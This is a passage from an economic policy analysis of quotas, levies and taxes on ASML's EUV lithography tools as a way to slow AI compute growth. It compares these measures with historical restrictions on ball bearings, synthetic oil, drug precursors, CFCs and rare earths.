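ASML appears to charge less for its EUV tools than economic theory predicts. A monopolist that maximises profit sets its price so that its margin equals one divided by the elasticity of demand. ASML's 57.5% margin would fit an elasticity of about 1.7, but the estimates of substitution above suggest that the elasticity for EUV tools is only 0.1 to 0.3 over several years. When the elasticity is below one, raising the price increases profit, because revenue rises while the company builds fewer machines.

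One explanation for ASML's pricing is that its new tools compete with its older ones. This is more ordinary than Patel's explanation, which is that ASML is one of the most generous companies in the world. ASML's managers said on the July earnings call, according to Statementdog's transcript, that every new generation of tools is meant to lower the customer's cost of printing a pattern. Otherwise, chipmakers would keep using the older method. A UBS analyst suggested that TSMC is making this choice now, by printing some layers with three standard EUV exposures because High-NA tools are too expensive.

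That explains the price of a new generation better than the price of standard EUV tools, which chipmakers can no longer easily do without. For standard tools, ASML's dependence on a few large customers probably matters more. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23% of ASML for €3.85 billion and to put another €1.38 billion into its research, much of it on EUV. They would have been less willing to invest if they had expected ASML to take all the benefit. A customer as large as TSMC can also delay adopting High-NA or support a new toolmaker such as Substrate.

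ASML can also earn more by selling upgrades for tools it delivered years ago. ASML (2026) said that many of these upgrades are now software, so they raise output immediately and take little machine time, and that customers will take whatever improves productivity. Very profitable service and upgrade items helped lift its gross margin to 54% in the second quarter. ASML therefore already collects some of the scarcity profits from installed tools.

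ASML's list prices may also rise. 杨 cites analysts at RBC Capital Markets, who think strong profits at TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix make this a good time for ASML to charge more. Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools* that the company wants to charge for all the advantages of its tools, not only the extra wafers they print. According to 中财网, brokers expect the increases to show up from 2027. Hsiao (2026) adds in *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash* that contract chipmakers, memory makers and packaging companies are all raising prices this year, which suggests that Nvidia will face higher bills from several suppliers.

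ASML and a government imposing a levy would be competing for the same money. If ASML raises its price by $200 million, the government can collect $200 million less per tool before buyers start to drop out.

### Who gains from a quota

Suppose that in 2028 ASML can build 110 EUV tools for $150 million each and sells them for $350 million each, the most that the least eager of the 110 buyers would pay. A quota then limits sales to 55 tools. The least eager of the 55 remaining buyers would pay up to $1.35 billion, so the right to buy a tool at the old price is now worth $1 billion, or $55 billion for all 55 tools.

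| Policy | ASML's gross profit | Value of free permits to chipmakers | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | $22 billion | None | None |
| Quota, ASML raises its price to $1.35 billion | $66 billion | None | None |
| Quota, free permits, ASML keeps its price | $11 billion | $55 billion | None |
| Quota, auctioned permits, ASML keeps its price | $11 billion | None | $55 billion |

Every quota case has 55 tools, so compute falls by the same amount in each. Giving permits away instead of auctioning them wouldn't make compute cheaper. European power companies received most of their carbon permits free from 2005, but they still added the permits' market value to the price of electricity because they could have sold any permit they didn't use.

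Auctioning permits is harder when only one company sells the tools. A permit is useless without a tool, so if ASML raised its price to $1.35 billion, free permits would be worth nothing and nobody would bid at an auction. To collect the $55 billion, a government would have to cap ASML's price or tax its extra profit.

Adding a levy of $1 billion per tool wouldn't reliably work either. If the amount buyers will pay falls in a straight line as the number of tools rises, ASML would maximise its profit by charging $750 million on top of the levy and selling only 33 tools. Compute would then fall by more than the government intended.

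Auction revenue could help solve the political problem of a worldwide quota. With $55 billion a year, governments could offer substantial compensation to Taiwan and South Korea, the countries with the most to lose. Free permits for TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix would compensate the same countries through their companies, but newcomers such as Terafab would get no free permits unless the rules reserved some for them.

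### What a freeze would be worth to chipmakers

A freeze on sales would make every installed tool more valuable, and its owner wouldn't need a permit. Suppose the freeze leaves the world with 340 EUV tools, 10% fewer than without it. If chipmakers had no substitutes, a year's use of each tool would be worth about $1 billion more, or $340 billion for all of them. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 and a tool cost share of 0.4%, the increase would be about $38 million per tool, or $13 billion in total. The true figure would start closer to the higher estimate and fall as chipmakers found alternatives.

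TSMC owns more EUV tools than any other company, so it could gain the most. It would sell fewer wafers than planned, but because demand is inelastic, its customers would spend more on them in total. TSMC would have to raise its prices to collect this money. If it did not, Nvidia and other customers with reserved capacity would keep much of the scarcity profits instead.

Chipmakers therefore have a reason to accept a freeze on new tools and to oppose an annual charge on existing ones. No chipmaker appears to have asked for a freeze yet, but if one were in place, they might well defend it alongside campaigners who want to slow AI for other reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called such an alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gained when American towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays.

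Such support would help a freeze last, but owners would also lobby to keep upgrades and servicing outside the rules. ASML would want the same exemptions, since it could no longer make money from new tools. Nvidia, the cloud companies and the AI companies would oppose a freeze, and together they have much more money at stake.

### Japanese cars and memory chips in the 1980s

In 1981 Japan agreed, under American pressure, to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year, about 8% fewer than in 1980. It raised the limit to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985. Japan's trade ministry gave each carmaker a free share of the limit, based largely on past sales.

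Robert Crandall of the Brookings Institution estimated in 1984 that the limit had raised the price of a Japanese car by about $1,000 and the price of an American car by about $400. An extra $1,000 on each of 1.68 million Japanese cars comes to $1.7 billion a year, which Japanese carmakers shared with their American dealers. In a later study of the years to 1990, Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes estimated that American buyers lost roughly $13 billion and American carmakers gained roughly $10 billion. A tariff with the same effect would have raised about $11 billion for the US Treasury.

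Japanese companies sent larger and better-equipped models because the limit applied to the number of cars, not their value. The economist Robert Feenstra found that about two-thirds of the first year's rise in import prices was due to better cars. A quota on the number of lithography tools would encourage ASML to improve its tools in the same way. The limit also gave Japanese carmakers another reason to build factories in the United States, since it didn't apply to cars made there, and by the late 1980s they were exporting fewer cars than it allowed.

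American chipmakers had accused Japanese companies of selling memory chips below cost. Under the semiconductor agreement of 1986, the US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company from its costs. A side letter also set an expectation that foreign companies would have 20% of Japan's chip market within five years, about twice their share at the time. In April 1987 the United States decided that Japan wasn't complying and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.

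Japan's trade ministry meanwhile pressed the country's chipmakers to cut production. Memory prices, which usually fall every year, rose in 1988 as demand recovered. Japanese companies made about three-quarters of the world's DRAM, so they received most of the extra profit, and American computer makers paid much of it. Most American chipmakers had already left the DRAM business. Micron, which had stayed, went from a loss of about $23 million in its 1987 financial year to a profit of about $98 million in 1988. The high prices also helped Samsung, a Korean company outside the agreement, establish itself in a market it later led.

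Memory prices rose partly because demand recovered, so the agreement didn't create all of these profits. In both cases, the United States asked for the restriction and left Japan to run it, so most of the rent on Japanese goods stayed with Japanese companies. If the Netherlands ran a tool quota and let ASML set its own price, the rent would go to ASML. The American and Asian governments whose companies paid it would probably demand a share before agreeing to the quota.

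### Taxing tools, chips or computing

A government could also tax AI chips or the use of computing power. To raise $1.2 billion per gigawatt, it could set any of these rates:

| Tax | Rate | Who pays it to the government | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual charge on EUV tools | About $340 million per tool | A handful of chipmakers | Phone and computer chips |
| Tax on AI chips | 3.4% of Nvidia's $35 billion | Chip designers or importers | Little, if the law defines AI chips well |
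| Tax on computing | 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for five years | Data centre operators | Chips already installed |

If each tax raises the cost of compute by 2.4% and nobody finds a substitute, each reduces compute by 3.5%. The tool charge also takes money from people who have nothing to do with AI. Applied to 340 tools, it would raise about $117 billion a year. AI used about 105 tools in 2026 by the estimate above, so only $36 billion of that would come from AI.

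A tax early in the supply chain can also grow as companies pass it on. If TSMC and Nvidia kept their percentage margins, each extra dollar of TSMC's costs would add about $2.60 to its price and more than $10 to Nvidia's. Doubling the price of tools would then raise the cost of a gigawatt by about $2 billion instead of $195 million, and delay AI compute by just over three weeks instead of two days. This is the best reason to think the earlier estimates for a tool levy are too low, but it applies only when companies set prices by adding a percentage to their costs, which is less likely in a sold-out market.

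A tax on chips can slow AI at a rate that looks ordinary for a tax, because spending on chips is much larger than spending on tools. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a US technology lobby group, calculates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6% tax on building a data centre. If a 15.6% tax applied worldwide and buyers responded as in the earlier examples (n = 1.5), compute would fall by 20%, a delay of about 12 weeks. A charge on EUV tools would have to be $2.2 billion per tool each year to add as much to the cost.

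### The American tariff on AI chips

The United States already has a 25% tariff on AI chips, but it doesn't cover most of the ones that matter. President Trump imposed it in January 2026 under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) explains that the tariff covers only logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth. It also has seven exemptions based on how the chips are used, including one for American data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers paid almost none of the tariff on the $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026.

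The exemption may not last. Stan reports that the Commerce Department was due to review it by 1 July and had published nothing by late August. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) says the exemption was still under review in late October and covers only sites above 100 megawatts.

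Separate tariffs on countries that the United States accuses of overproduction will not change this. *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026) reports that the official notice leaves out chips because Section 232 already covers them, and that an annex excludes IT equipment.

CCIA, whose members include companies that would pay the tariff, estimates that ending the tariff exemption would put $900 billion of American data centre investment at risk between 2027 and 2031, or $180 billion a year. CCIA also says that suppliers can't keep up with demand. In such a shortage, sellers might absorb part of the tariff, and less investment would be at risk than CCIA estimates. But Nvidia could sell the same chips to data centres in other countries, so American buyers would have to pay most of a national tariff to keep their share. The tariff would then mainly change where the chips go, and the world's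 supply would fall much less than American investment.

The January order also reserves the power to tax chipmaking equipment, which would include lithography tools. An American import tariff on these tools would raise costs for Intel, Terafab and TSMC's factories in Arizona. While ASML is sold out, any tool these companies didn't buy would go to Taiwan or South Korea.

### The debate over a compute tax

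Interest in taxing computing power grew quickly in early 2026, mostly because of worries about jobs. PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on two versions of the tax, one paid by data centre operators and the other by businesses and consumers for each token they use. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants the revenue to go directly to the public. The Nobel laureate economist Simon Johnson called the tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation".

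The economist Brian Albrecht agrees that a compute tax would slow automation but thinks that would be a mistake. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, starts from the standard result in tax theory that governments should tax what people consume, not the inputs businesses use, so that companies don't choose worse ways of producing things. Pascual Restrepo of Yale makes the related point that more expensive computing would also hold back drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. This objection applies even more strongly to lithography tools, which are inputs to nearly every advanced chip.

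However, the theory assumes that the activity's price includes any harm it does to others. If faster AI progress creates serious risks for people who have no say in it, even a tax on an input can improve matters. Albrecht considers this possibility but distrusts such claims, and suggests that computing may benefit others in ways that would justify a subsidy. Albrecht and Johnson therefore disagree mostly about AI's effects and only partly about taxes.

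Albrecht's practical objections to taxing computing are reasons to tax tools instead. A law taxing computing would have to say whether a video game or a phone's autocorrect counts, and companies would relabel their work to avoid the tax. EUV tools are easy to define and count. Albrecht also warns that an American tax on computing would push data centres abroad. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, gives the same warning and names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places that already attract data centres. Moving a data centre wouldn't avoid a tax on the tools that made its chips if every country with advanced chip factories collected it.

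A levy on lithography tools would be a poor fit for the most flexible proposal for taxing AI. Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell, in a paper summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell*, argue that nobody knows whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive, and that any fixed tax or subsidy does great damage if the guess is wrong. They propose a national sales tax on AI use, with a rate tied to wages or unemployment caused by AI. An independent body would raise the rate when AI hurt workers and turn the tax into a subsidy when it helped them. A government could change such a tax within months, but a levy on new tools would affect factories that open a year or two later and run for a decade, when the labour market might be entirely different.

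## Earlier restrictions on small but needed inputs

No government has rationed lithography tools worldwide, so any estimate of how chipmakers would respond is partly a guess. But governments have cut off, taxed or rationed other inputs that cost little compared with the products that need them. In 1943 the United States bombed Germany's ball-bearing factories. In the 1990s it closed suppliers of drug ingredients, and it taxed and phased out CFCs, the gases then used in refrigerators. In 2010 and again in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. Users usually found a way around the shortage within a year or two, though some of their workarounds are not available to chipmakers.

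### German ball bearings, 1943 to 1944

*War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) traces the American choice of targets partly to the economist Wassily Leontief, who mapped how much each industry buys from every other. Leontief's method assumed fixed proportions (in Hicks's terms, an elasticity of substitution of zero), so a third fewer bearings would mean a third fewer tanks. Ball bearings seemed an ideal target. They were a small part of the cost of a tank or an aircraft engine, but nearly every machine with turning parts used them, and factories around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's supply.

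After the war, American investigators studied factory records and questioned German officials. Their *Summary Report (European War)* (United States Strategic Bombing Survey, 1945) states that 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943, and that in September its factories made only 35% as many bearings as before the raid. If output elsewhere in Germany held steady, the country had lost about a third of its bearing supply. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers. They could not sustain such losses and did not bomb Schweinfurt again for four months.

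Germany used the pause to appoint an official with unlimited priority for workers and materials, and to spread production over many sites. The bombs had damaged buildings much more than the machines inside them, so factories could restart quickly. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. By the autumn of 1944 output was back to its earlier level despite further raids. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

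The economist Mancur Olson explained this result in 1962. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU that summarises his explanation, many German machines used ball bearings where plain bearings, which have no rolling parts, would have worked. When ball bearings became scarce, manufacturers used plain bearings wherever they could and saved the ball bearings for machines that needed them.

Olson then generalised the point in a 1963 book on British food supplies, arguing that no good is essential in itself because it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". By 1942 Britain was importing food at half the rate of the war's first months, yet people ate about as many calories as before, with more bread and potatoes and less sugar and fruit. Poorer countries that had grown nearly all their own food sometimes did worse, because they had fewer luxuries to give up.

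Adapting took a lot of resources even where it worked. Harrison and Voth report that Germany moved 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944, which used more than 70% of its available building materials. The moves were a response to all the bombing, and the raids on bearings were a small part of that. At first, civilians bore most of the burden of adapting.

The raids may have failed only because they stopped. EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022) reproduces answers given to Allied interrogators, apparently by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister. The answers list ball bearings among the industries whose destruction could have left Germany defenceless. Speer knew the industry well, but this was a defeated minister's opinion about attacks that never took place.

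The attack on synthetic oil in 1944 gives some support to Speer's view. The plants made 310,000 tons a month before the raids and 17,000 tons in September, a fall of about 95%. As with bearings, Germany repaired the damage fast, putting up to 350,000 people to work on it. Leuna, the largest plant, was running again about ten days after the first raid. But the bombers kept coming back. They attacked Leuna 22 times and held its output to an average of 9% of capacity. This took 18,328 tons of bombs, about 50% more than they dropped on the bearing industry. Germany used up its fuel stocks in six months, cut pilot training, and lost tanks that had run out of petrol.

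Olson accepted that substitution reached its limit with oil. Germany was already using synthetic oil in place of the crude oil it lacked, and the synthetic oil plants were too large and complex to scatter. The Allies also attacked these plants much more persistently, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the nature of oil and how much from the persistence of the attacks.

Olson's argument is a problem for a quota on EUV tools, because a shortage first hits the uses that buyers value least, and AI companies can usually outbid phone makers. AI used perhaps 105 of the 250 to 300 tools installed in early 2026. If AI companies could outbid everyone else for all of that capacity, the fleet could shrink by about three-fifths before output of AI chips fell. This margin would soon disappear, because at 1.8-fold growth a year, AI would need 189 tools in 2027 and 340 in 2028, as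 many as the whole fleet at the end of 2026.

### Drug ingredients in the 1990s

Making the illegal drug methamphetamine requires ingredients, called precursors, that also have legal uses. The precursors are a small part of the street price, most of which pays dealers and smugglers for their risks. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain that precursors looked like a good target for drug control because only a few companies make the main ones. The drug itself is fairly simple to make, but its main precursors require a complex, large-scale industrial process.

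In May 1995 the American government shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the country's methamphetamine precursors. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to the drug fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and use among arrestees by 55%. If total use fell by half while the price tripled, the elasticity of demand was about 0.6. Cutting off a cheap input made the final product much more expensive, as Marshall's theory predicts.

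The price returned to normal within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and arrests took longer but were close to their old levels within 18 months, because producers had found other sources. Dobkin and colleagues describe the same response to each federal law on precursors from 1988 to 2000. Every law left some form of the ingredients unregulated, and producers switched to it.

State laws had a different weakness. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited shop sales of medicines that contain the precursors. Dobkin and colleagues compared states that acted early with those that acted late, and estimated that the limits closed 36% of illegal laboratories. Most of these were small, so domestic production fell by only about 25%. The researchers found no change in price or consumption, and thought users had switched to supplies from outside their state. Imports from Mexico were rising at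 the time.

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of such measures in five countries. They judged 14 measures effective and 23 ineffective. The failures had restricted chemicals that producers weren't using, had concentrated on small operations, or had left suppliers free to find other sources and routes. Their counts also suggest that it helps to intervene early in the supply chain:

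| Where the measure applied | Measures | Judged effective |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a supplier | 2 | 2 |
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Shops | 25 | 7 |

These numbers are small and partly count the same event twice. Giommoni and colleagues attribute a 70-percentage-point fall in purity to the 1995 closures and a 68-point fall to a federal law of the same year. The studies behind the two figures almost certainly describe the same collapse but attribute it to different causes. One team produced much of this research, and critics say the team often overlooked other explanations for sudden market changes.

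With that caution, the record for cocaine is relevant to whether a quota should cover DUV tools. In 1989 the United States restricted a chemical used to make cocaine. Cocaine's price rose by 36%, and the effect lasted one to two years. Producers could use a close substitute, and American output of it surged in the early 2000s. When the government restricted the substitute as well in 2006, cocaine's price doubled. The share of people who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32% and showed little or no recovery by the time the data ended, five to eight years later. Other events may have contributed, including a Mexican campaign against traffickers that began around the same time.

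A quota that only one country applied to its own factories would resemble the state laws, because chips can cross borders even more easily than drugs. One study that Giommoni and colleagues include found that American limits raised domestic production costs by 114% to 190%, but that Mexican imports offset 62% to 83% of the effect on the drug's price. A limit on ASML's output would be more like closing the two suppliers in 1995, except that no other company is ready to take over ASML's customers.

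### The phase-out of CFCs

CFCs cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, blew the bubbles in insulating foam and cleaned electronic parts. They also destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987, governments agreed first to limit CFC production and later to end it.

The United States used both a quota and a tax on CFCs. From 1989 its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave each producer and importer free, tradable allowances based on its 1986 sales. Congress added an excise tax from January 1990. The tax started at $1.37 a pound on the most common CFCs, which had sold for well under a dollar a pound, and rose to $5.35 by 1995. It was partly meant to collect the scarcity profits that free allowances would otherwise have given the chemical companies. Free permits for lithography tools would create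 the same problem.

A refrigerator contained roughly three pounds of CFCs, most of it in the foam. Congress did not tax CFCs used in rigid insulating foam in 1990, and taxed them at only about 25 cents a pound from 1991 to 1993. Even at the full 1990 rate, the tax on three pounds would have been about $4, too little to stop people from buying an appliance that sold for several hundred dollars. But makers of electronics and flexible foam paid the full tax, which roughly doubled or tripled the price of their CFCs, so they had a good reason to use less.

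American production of the two most common CFCs fell by roughly 40% between 1989 and 1990. The cap on production was still close to the 1986 level, so the allowances can't have forced the cut. Presumably the drop came partly from the tax and partly from companies' reluctance to design new products around chemicals that would soon be phased out. The economist Robert Stavins has suggested that the tax, rather than the allowances, may have become the binding limit on production.

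The quota later became the main limit. The government cut it to a quarter of the 1986 level for 1994 and ended nearly all production and imports in January 1996. No tax could have guaranteed an end by that date, because some owners of old equipment would have paid almost any price.

The CFC tax is the nearest precedent for a levy on lithography tools, and it worked by getting manufacturers to replace the taxed input. Chemical companies brought replacements to market in the early 1990s, and carmakers switched their new models to them within a few years. Americans kept buying refrigerators and air-conditioned cars throughout. The switch protected the ozone layer, but a levy meant to reduce the number of AI chips would work only if making the tools scarce also made the chips scarce.

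Stockpiles caused less trouble than they might have. Companies gained little by buying CFCs early, because Congress taxed the stocks they held when the tax began and again when it rose. A levy on lithography tools could do the same by charging for machines already installed. The government also wanted some stocks, because more than 100 million cars still had air conditioners that needed CFCs. In late 1993 the EPA asked DuPont, the largest producer, to keep making them for a year longer than it had planned.

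Illegal trade was a bigger problem. CFCs were still being made abroad, because the treaty allowed developing countries to produce them until 2010 and Russia missed its own deadline. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year into the United States, often labelled as recycled CFCs, which were legal to import. At the 1995 rate, a smuggler avoided $160 in tax on each 30-pound cylinder. Cheating returned after the worldwide ban. From about 2013 monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected about 7,000 tonnes a year of new emissions from eastern China, which stopped after the findings became public.

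An EUV tool weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs ASML's engineers to install it, so relabelling one and smuggling it over a border is impractical. Chips would be far easier to smuggle, but under a worldwide quota on tools, smuggling chips could only change who got them.

The Montreal Protocol lasted because it gave countries reasons to stay. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and a fund supported by rich countries paid poorer ones to convert their factories. DuPont and its rivals could also sell CFC replacements at higher prices. Revenue from a quota on lithography tools could pay for a similar fund, but the chip industry would have no replacement product to sell.

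### China's rare-earth limits of 2010

In 2010 China produced about 97% of the world's rare earths. It had limited exports for years, and that July it cut the quota for the rest of the year, leaving the full-year quota 40% below that of 2009. In September, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese patrol boats, shipments to Japan stopped for about two months.

Prices rose sharply, and by mid-2011 neodymium, the main rare earth in strong magnets, cost more than ten times as much as at the start of 2010. Prices then fell, and most of the increase was gone within about two years. China did not abolish the quotas until 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, so prices fell while the restriction was still in force.

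Buyers had needed less than expected. In 2011 legal exports reached only about 60% of China's rare earth quota. The political scientist Eugene Gholz, who studied the episode for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2014, found that oil refiners used less in their catalysts and that magnet makers wasted less and changed their alloys. Smugglers took a large quantity out of China, and some exporters turned the metals into simple alloys that the quota didn't cover. Foreign manufacturers could also buy finished magnets from China, since the quota applied only to raw materials. Output of the cars and electronics that contain rare earths did not visibly fall.

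New mines opened too late to have caused the drop in prices, which then hurt their owners. The American company Molycorp reopened a mine in California but went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas, an Australian company, survived with the help of a $250 million Japanese loan and began refining in Malaysia around the end of 2012. Japan's dependence on China for rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade.

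### The limits of 2025 and 2026

China chose its next restrictions more carefully. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, it began to require licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Most of the seven were heavier elements, which let magnets work at high temperatures and which almost nobody outside China could refine.

The sums involved were small. The United States imported about $170 million worth of rare-earth metals and compounds in 2024, less than the price of a single EUV tool. The magnets in an electric car's motor cost about $100.

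By May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year before, and factories began to stop. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki halted production of its Swift car. Carmakers held few magnets in stock, and replacing a magnet means redesigning and testing the part around it. In Europe, the price of dysprosium, one of the seven elements, tripled within about a month.

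The magnet shortage eased because China issued more licences. China reached an understanding with the United States in June, and by August magnet exports were higher than a year earlier. Yttrium, which manufacturers use in heat-resistant coatings, stayed scarce. Its price in Europe rose from under $10 a kilogram at the start of the year to more than $120 in November.

In October China announced much wider rules. They would have required a licence even for foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, with special scrutiny of uses in advanced chips. Three weeks later China agreed to suspend the rules for a year in return for American concessions. In January 2026 it banned exports to Japan, for military use, of goods that have both civilian and military uses. These goods include some rare earths.

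Car production fell in 2025 but not in 2010, although the metals were similar and China dominated supply both times. The 2025 licences also covered magnets, which closed the easiest way around the earlier quota, and they applied to elements with fewer alternative suppliers. They took effect so abruptly that manufacturers had no time to redesign anything. The elasticity of substitution for rare earths may be fairly high over three years but nearly zero over two months.

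The episode gave governments a reason to pay for alternatives even at a loss. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which now owns Molycorp's old mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, which protects it from the kind of price fall that ruined Molycorp. Governments that wanted a rival to ASML could offer a similar guarantee, though a lasting quota would keep tool prices high without one.

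### Where EUV tools fit

The table puts the cases side by side, with Germany's synthetic oil as a separate row.

| Case | Substitutes | Stocks | Suppliers | Time to restore or replace supply | Coverage | Effect on the final product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings, 1943 | Plain bearings in many uses | Large | Half from one town | About a year | Half of output, with a four-month pause | None measurable |
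| Synthetic oil, 1944 | Very few | About six months | 13 main plants | Days or weeks, until the next raid | Every major plant, repeatedly | Aircraft and tanks without fuel |
| Drug precursors, 1995 | Unregulated forms | Unknown | Two, with perhaps over half | 4 to 18 months | One country | Use about halved, then recovered |
| CFCs, 1990s | New chemicals and recycling | Large | Five in the United States, more abroad | Several years, planned in advance | Nearly every country, with later deadlines for some | None visible |
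| Rare earths, 2010 | Thriftier use | Moderate | China, about 97% | Two to three years | Raw materials only | None visible |
| Rare earths, 2025 | Few at short notice | Small | China, about 90% of magnets | Several years | Magnets too | Some car factories stopped |
| EUV tools | DUV for memory, few for advanced logic | About 340 working tools | ASML alone | Unlikely before 2030 | Depends on the rule | Not yet tried |

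ASML is the only supplier of EUV tools, so in that respect they are more exposed to restriction than any of these inputs. When the United States closed two precursor suppliers, others could expand. Even in rare earths, China had a few competitors in 2010 with mines they could reopen.

New supply of lithography tools would also take longer to appear. Supplies of bearings from Schweinfurt and of precursors returned to normal within about a year and a half, because people already knew how to make them and needed only buildings, machines or a new source. A rival to ASML would first have to develop the technology.

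It is harder to say which earlier case lithography resembles in the availability of substitutes. Memory makers can do without EUV, as Micron did until 2025, much as German engineers could use plain bearings in some places where they had fitted ball bearings. The finest layers of a 3 nm processor are closer to synthetic oil, which Germany could not readily replace. A quota on EUV tools alone would still let chipmakers use DUV multi-patterning, much as the 1989 rule left cocaine producers a substitute.

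A worldwide quota would cover more than most of these restrictions did. The American precursor laws left other countries free to produce, China's limits left its own factories fully supplied, and the restrictions on China's chipmakers let everyone else keep buying. Only the CFC treaty tried to limit the whole world, and it took a decade and a fund to achieve most of its aim.

The clearest difference between EUV tools and the earlier inputs is that an EUV tool stays in the factory and keeps printing wafers. Bearings, fuel, CFCs and magnets all leave in the finished product or are used up, so a manufacturer that can't get more has to stop once its stock runs out. The 340 installed EUV tools equal about five years of ASML's output at the 2026 rate, and use hardly depletes them. A ban on new tools could therefore never have the effect that the oil raids had in six months.

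Growing demand for AI compute would also outpace any gain from substitution, whereas the earlier problems ended once Germany had restored its supply of bearings or a refrigerator maker had changed its coolant. By the earlier estimate, chipmakers might eventually get 1.5 to 2.4 times as much compute from the same number of EUV tools. That would postpone the shortage by 5 to 11 months if the demand for gigawatts grows 2.5-fold a year, or by 8 to 18 months if it grows 1.8-fold. After that, chipmakers would need another round of substitution, and they would already have used the easiest options.
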